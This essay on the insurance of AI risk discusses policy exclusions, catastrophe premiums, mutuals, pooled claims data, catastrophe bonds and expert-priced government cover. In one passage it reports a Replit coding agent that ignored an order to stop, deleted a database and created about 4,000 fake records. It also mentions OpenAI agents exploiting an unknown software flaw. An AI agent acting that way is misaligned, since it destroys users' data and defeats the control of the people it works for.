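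Insurers partly make up for the missing claims with simulated tests. Munich Re and its customer agree on an accuracy target for an AI system, and the policy pays if the system falls short. AIUC requires customers to meet its safety standard, and outside testers check compliance every quarter. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can attack a live AI system to look for weaknesses far more cheaply than they could test a nuclear plant.

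These tests measure common errors well. Suppose an AI agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 test tasks. Its error rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 2.3%. If a customer gives it a million similar tasks a year and a mistake costs $10 on average, the insurer can expect losses of about $200,000 a year.

Suppose none of the 10,000 tests ends in disaster. The 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster per task is then 3 in 10,000, so a million tasks a year could still lead to about 300 disasters. More tests without a disaster would lower the bound, but only for conditions like those in the tests. An agent might behave differently with access to a real bank account, or after another agent had misled it.

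Insurers also can't always test the system they would be covering. An analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers can't evaluate the strongest models because developers limit access to them and benchmarks have become too easy. Even when an insurer can run tests, the customer may switch to a new model before the policy ends. Some policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Others exclude any system whose workings the customer can't explain.

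### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that don't mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. Insurers collected no premium specifically for this risk, and many now want the option to exclude it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to National Law Review, one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. An insurer could invoke it even if AI was only one of several causes.

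Bloomberg Law reports that a review of state records found 2,369 filings by mid-2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, across 49 states. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, and state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Neither the number of filings nor the number of insurance groups measures how many customers have lost cover.

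Some proposed exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover because someone accused it of using AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. Marsh has a commercial interest because it arranges cover for those clients. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

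### How exclusions stop the feedback

Suppose AI errors cause 100 losses a year among an insurer's 10,000 customers. Under silent cover, the insurer pays for these losses, but its staff may not record that AI was involved. Once the insurer excludes AI, most of the affected customers have no reason to file a claim.

The credibility weight on the insurer's own AI claims then stays at zero, however many years pass. The insurer's estimate depends only on its initial belief and anything it learns from other insurers or public reports.

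As a result, claims correct low estimates of losses much more reliably than high ones. Suppose AI losses in some line of business cost $1 million a year. An insurer that expects $300,000 will sell cover, pay more in claims than it expected and raise its estimate. An insurer that expects $3 million may exclude the risk, and then it will receive no claims that could correct its estimate. If many insurers behave like this, most of the uncorrected estimates will be too high, and businesses will go without cover that an insurer could have sold at a profit.

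For catastrophes, claims can take decades to correct the optimists too.

Exclusions can also improve the data if insurers sell separate AI policies to replace the cover they remove, because claims on those policies are already labelled as AI losses. From 2020 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, phased in a rule that every policy must state whether it covers cyber losses, and CSIS wants state regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a "healthy market correction" but want insurers to offer replacement cover too. How much insurers learn depends on how many customers buy that cover. If only 5% do, and they are typical, the insurer in the example will see five AI losses a year instead of 100. Buyers probably won't be typical, because businesses that make risky use of AI have more reason to buy.

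### What a premium of 6% to 10% implies

Insurers may refuse to cover catastrophic AI risk, as they did with nuclear power in its early days and as many did with terrorism after 2001. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer leading AI developers catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects no cover much beyond $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, so the AI cover would cost at least 12 times as much for the same limit.

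If insurers charged only for expected losses, and every covered loss used up the whole limit, the yearly chance of a loss would equal the premium divided by the limit. A price of 6% would imply one loss in about 17 years for each developer, and 10% would imply one in 10. Real premiums also have to pay for expenses and for the risk the insurer takes. If expenses take a share e of the premium, and the charge for uncertainty is m times the expected loss, then

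chance of a full-limit loss = (premium ÷ limit) × (1 − e) / (1 + m)

The table uses the 30% for expenses that Chernick and colleagues assumed for nuclear insurance. For uncertainty it uses either twice the expected loss, as in the hurricane premium for Monroe County, or five times:

| What the premium pays for | Chance at a price of 6% | Chance at a price of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses only | 6.0% (one in 17 years) | 10.0% (one in 10) |
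| Losses and expenses | 4.2% (one in 24) | 7.0% (one in 14) |
| Losses, expenses and an uncertainty charge of twice the expected loss | 1.4% (one in 71) | 2.3% (one in 43) |
| Losses, expenses and an uncertainty charge of five times the expected loss | 0.7% (one in 143) | 1.2% (one in 86) |

The largest and smallest figures differ by a factor of 14. The true figure could be lower than the smallest if part of the premium pays for losses that don't reach the limit. These prices are not an insurance industry forecast of AI catastrophe, because they come from conversations about policies that nobody has sold, and an underwriter who doesn't want the business may name a high price to discourage the customer. A $300 million loss would also use up a $300 million policy, but it would be far less severe than the disasters in the expert forecasts.

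Claims data could eventually narrow the range. An insurer would need about 65 years of cover without a loss to favour a 1.4% yearly chance of loss over a 6% chance at odds of 20 to 1. If five developers bought policies and their risks were independent, that would take 13 years, but few people expect the AI systems of 2039 to carry the same risks as today's.

### Compulsory cover and an industry mutual

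Several proposals try to get cover, feedback or both without waiting for insurers to change their minds. They would produce different kinds of information:

| Proposal | Regular information | Evidence about the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe cover from a mutual | Inspections of a few developers | Near misses scored by experts, and rare claims |
| Shared claims and incident data | Ordinary losses and their causes | Near misses scored by experts |
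| The CSIS plan | Incident reports and outside checks | Near misses scored by experts |
| Catastrophe bonds | Market prices | Investors' judgement, and rare payouts |
| Government cover priced by forecasts | Yearly expert surveys | Experts' judgement |

Trout would require the few most advanced AI developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, with limits of about $2 billion or more. They couldn't use a captive insurer, which they would own themselves, because it would be too close to them to act as a check. Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such large policies, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

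A mutual could inspect its members' safety practices, fund research and borrow engineers from the developers. The nuclear industry's insurers do similar things. Each member would also have a reason to watch the other members, because it would help pay for the others' accidents.

But a mutual for so few companies would see very few claims. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover and each has a 1% yearly chance of a full-limit loss. The mutual's expected loss is $100 million a year, so one disaster would use up 20 years of premiums that covered only expected losses. The mutual would need outside capital or the right to demand more money from its members after a loss. The chance of ten years without a claim would be 61%. If each developer's yearly chance of a loss were 2%, it would still be 36%, so a claim-free decade would favour the lower figure by only 1.7 to 1. Mutuals normally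 return surplus money to their members, and this one would have to avoid treating ten claim-free years as proof that it had charged too much.

Trout compares this with a broader mandate, under which many businesses would buy policies of about $100 million for all sorts of AI harm. He considers the broad mandate worse because insurers would wait for claims and put little effort into modelling catastrophes. But it would provide better feedback on ordinary losses, since thousands of businesses would produce far more claims than five developers. The narrow mandate might reduce the chance of catastrophe, but insurers would learn little about that chance from its claims.

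AIUC, where Trout works, could gain from compulsory AI insurance.

### Pooled claims and the anaesthesia example

Trout and colleagues propose a shared system for collecting claims, incidents and near misses in a standard format. Insurers would require an investigation of the cause before settling a large claim. They would also get data from model providers on how much each customer uses AI to calculate losses per unit of use, which isn't possible with today's incident databases. The report has 37 authors, including staff of AIUC, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse everything in it. Many of their employers would profit from a larger AI insurance market.

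The best precedent is the Closed Claims Project. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling confidential files on injured patients. Doctors studied the files for recurring causes and recommended safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for those who adopted them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues.

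Pooling claims doesn't explain all of the improvement, because monitoring equipment and training also improved over the same period. According to the report, death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. That is encouraging, but the share could have fallen just because patients filed more claims for minor injuries. If severe claims stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would also fall to 32%. Still, doctors could learn from these files how patients were being hurt, and they had enough cases to see the same mistakes repeated.

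Anaesthesia injuries are also common enough for doctors to check whether a change works. Suppose doctors give ten million anaesthetics a year and one patient in 10,000 dies, so 1,000 die each year. If a new monitor halves the death rate, about 500 people will die the following year, a drop far too large to be chance. Suppose instead that a safety measure halves the rate of some AI catastrophe from once in 100 years to once in 200. About 600 years would have to pass without a catastrophe before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

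Pooled AI claims could still help insurers prevent catastrophes if small and large failures share a cause. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a database and created about 4,000 fake records after its user told it to stop making changes. If many claims involved agents that ignored an order to stop, insurers could demand backups and tighter permissions. These measures might also prevent a much larger loss, though an expert would have to judge how much they reduce that risk.

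Competing insurers have little reason to share data that gives them an advantage. Trout and colleagues reply that AI loss data will go out of date too quickly to be worth hoarding, but that would also make the pooled data less valuable. Their argument works better for the causes of losses, which may stay the same from one AI model to the next, than for how often losses occur.

### The CSIS plan

CSIS proposes four measures, the first two of which are a federal incident database and a working group of regulators. Reporting to the database would be voluntary for routine incidents and compulsory for severe ones. The voluntary part copies an American aviation system in which pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of confidential reports a year in return for some protection from punishment. The working group would identify the gaps in coverage that AI exclusions leave and set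 the deadline for insurers to state what they cover.

The third measure is a federal backstop, which Congress would design now but introduce only once there was enough data. Private insurers would pay first, then an industry-financed fund, and the government would cover only the losses above both. Under the fourth measure, governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards, because insurers can't see how their customers use AI.

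The database would improve feedback the most. Voluntary reports wouldn't give a rate, since nobody would know how many incidents went unreported, but they could reveal near misses for experts to score. CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than cyber incidents, because an attacker learns nothing useful from a chatbot's invented medical code. That is true of ordinary errors, but in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw, and a detailed report could have helped attackers until someone fixed the flaw. Companies may therefore find it hardest to publish the near misses that would teach experts the most about catastrophes.

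The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that if developers choose and pay the licensed checkers, the checkers may become as lenient as the agencies that rated risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that governments would license the checkers and that the state bills it draws on would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a checker could still lose business by being strict. An insurer could look for lenient checkers by comparing the later claims of customers that different checkers had approved, at least for ordinary losses.

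Two other legal scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think concerns about AI's insurability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and a separate market will develop as it did for cyber insurance. Their argument is plausible for everyday losses but less convincing for catastrophes, which most cyber policies still exclude or cover only up to small limits.

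Fathom, a non-profit organisation that paid for the CSIS report, came up with the idea of licensed checkers. Weil and someone who works for Fathom are among the 37 people who wrote the shared-data report. The two reports' agreement on an incident database is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of insurance as a regulator, also recommend collecting incident data.

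### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose raising money from investors instead of insurers. Investors would buy a catastrophe bond, and a separate company would hold their money in safe assets. The AI developer would pay the investors each year. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he would probably benefit from such a market.

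They assume an expected loss of 2% of the cover each year, plus an extra charge of four to six times that because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover. The lowest price, 10%, is at the top of the range that Trout heard from insurers, but they estimated the 2% themselves.

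Each developer's payment would also depend on a safety index based on outside audits. Investors could trade the bonds, so prices might change within hours of a serious incident, while an insurer might not adjust its premiums until the next renewal.

But a price combines investors' estimate of the risk with the extra return they want for taking it. Suppose a bond pays 12% a year. If investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, the price implies an expected loss of 4%, and if they want five times, it implies 2%. The price could therefore double with no change in anyone's estimate of the risk. Reti and Weil say that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors didn't understand the risk or wanted a larger return for bearing it. Many would want a larger return because an AI disaster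 would probably also lower the value of their technology shares.

Defining a disaster is also difficult. If the bond pays only after a court decides who was responsible, victims could wait for years. Payment could be faster if it depended on something measurable, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, but the bond could then miss a disaster that happened in some other way. The price would also give no information about the risk of the very worst outcomes, because investors have no reason to demand compensation for losing money in a disaster they expect nobody to survive.

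### Government cover priced by forecasts

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters too large for private insurers. Developers who train models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a yearly survey. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1%, the expected loss and the fee would be $100 million. Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research.

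Nobody could wait for disasters to find out which experts deserved payment for good answers. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method published by Drazen Prelec in 2004. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts how many of the others will choose each one. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(share of experts who chose it / average share the experts predicted)

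where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of the experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but on average they had predicted that only 15% would say so. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the other 70% had an average predicted share of 85%, they score −0.19. People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do. An honest expert should therefore expect their own answer to be more popular than the group predicts, and can do best by giving it, as long as most of the others are honest too.

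Developers would still want low estimates, because they pay the fees. Trout suggests surveying mostly independent experts, fining anyone who colludes, and calculating each developer's fee without using its own answer.

This method rewards honesty, which is different from accuracy. If all the experts underestimate a risk for the same reason, they can answer honestly, collect their rewards and set a fee that is far too low. The fee would also depend heavily on which experts were chosen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI disagreements, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was about 200 times the sceptics'. Fees based on those two estimates would differ just as much, and each year's survey would mainly record whether people had changed their minds.

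### Can insurers regulate AI companies?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance will make AI safer, though supporters of these plans often hope it will do that as well as pay for the damage. Their doubt rests mainly on the record of cyber insurance. As CSIS summarises their work, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They may also have helped to finance the criminals by paying ransoms. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to find it just as hard to judge the safety of individual companies.

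Trout accepts much of this but argues that rough prices can still help. Insurers can base premiums on easily measured things, such as a company's size and how widely it uses AI. A developer that releases more AI products would then pay more, which might slow an unsafe race. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers now do with companies that don't use multi-factor authentication.

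Rough prices do much less to make a given amount of AI use safer. Suppose two developers of the same size each have $2 billion of cover. One has a 0.5% yearly chance of a loss that uses up the full cover and the other has a 2% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart and charges each $25 million. If the riskier developer became as safe as the other, it would cut the expected loss by $30 million a year, but its premium would stay the same. Trout's argument therefore supports using insurance to limit the amount of AI activity more than to reward careful companies.

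CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked shared incident data, common standards and a way to see inside their customers' systems, and that its plan would provide all three before the AI market matures. This answers the objection only if insurers use the information, but they could buy good safety data and still relax their standards to win a customer from a rival. That is one reason Trout prefers a single mutual for catastrophic risks.

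Liability insurance can also reduce feedback directly. Insurers save money when a customer has fewer accidents, but also when victims can't prove the customer was at fault. After some cyber attacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings were used as evidence of negligence. Trout proposes making companies disclose incidents and, for certain catastrophes, holding developers liable whether or not they were negligent, so that they gain nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness.

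The same problem could arise under the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies. The investor David Sacks, a member of its new AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives cover against personal lawsuits because of a safety problem reported internally under the agreement, Hindustan Times reports. He meant this to give the agreement some force. But executives who could lose this cover because of a written warning would have a strong reason to discourage staff from writing one, and such warnings are among the few early signs of a catastrophe that insurers could see.
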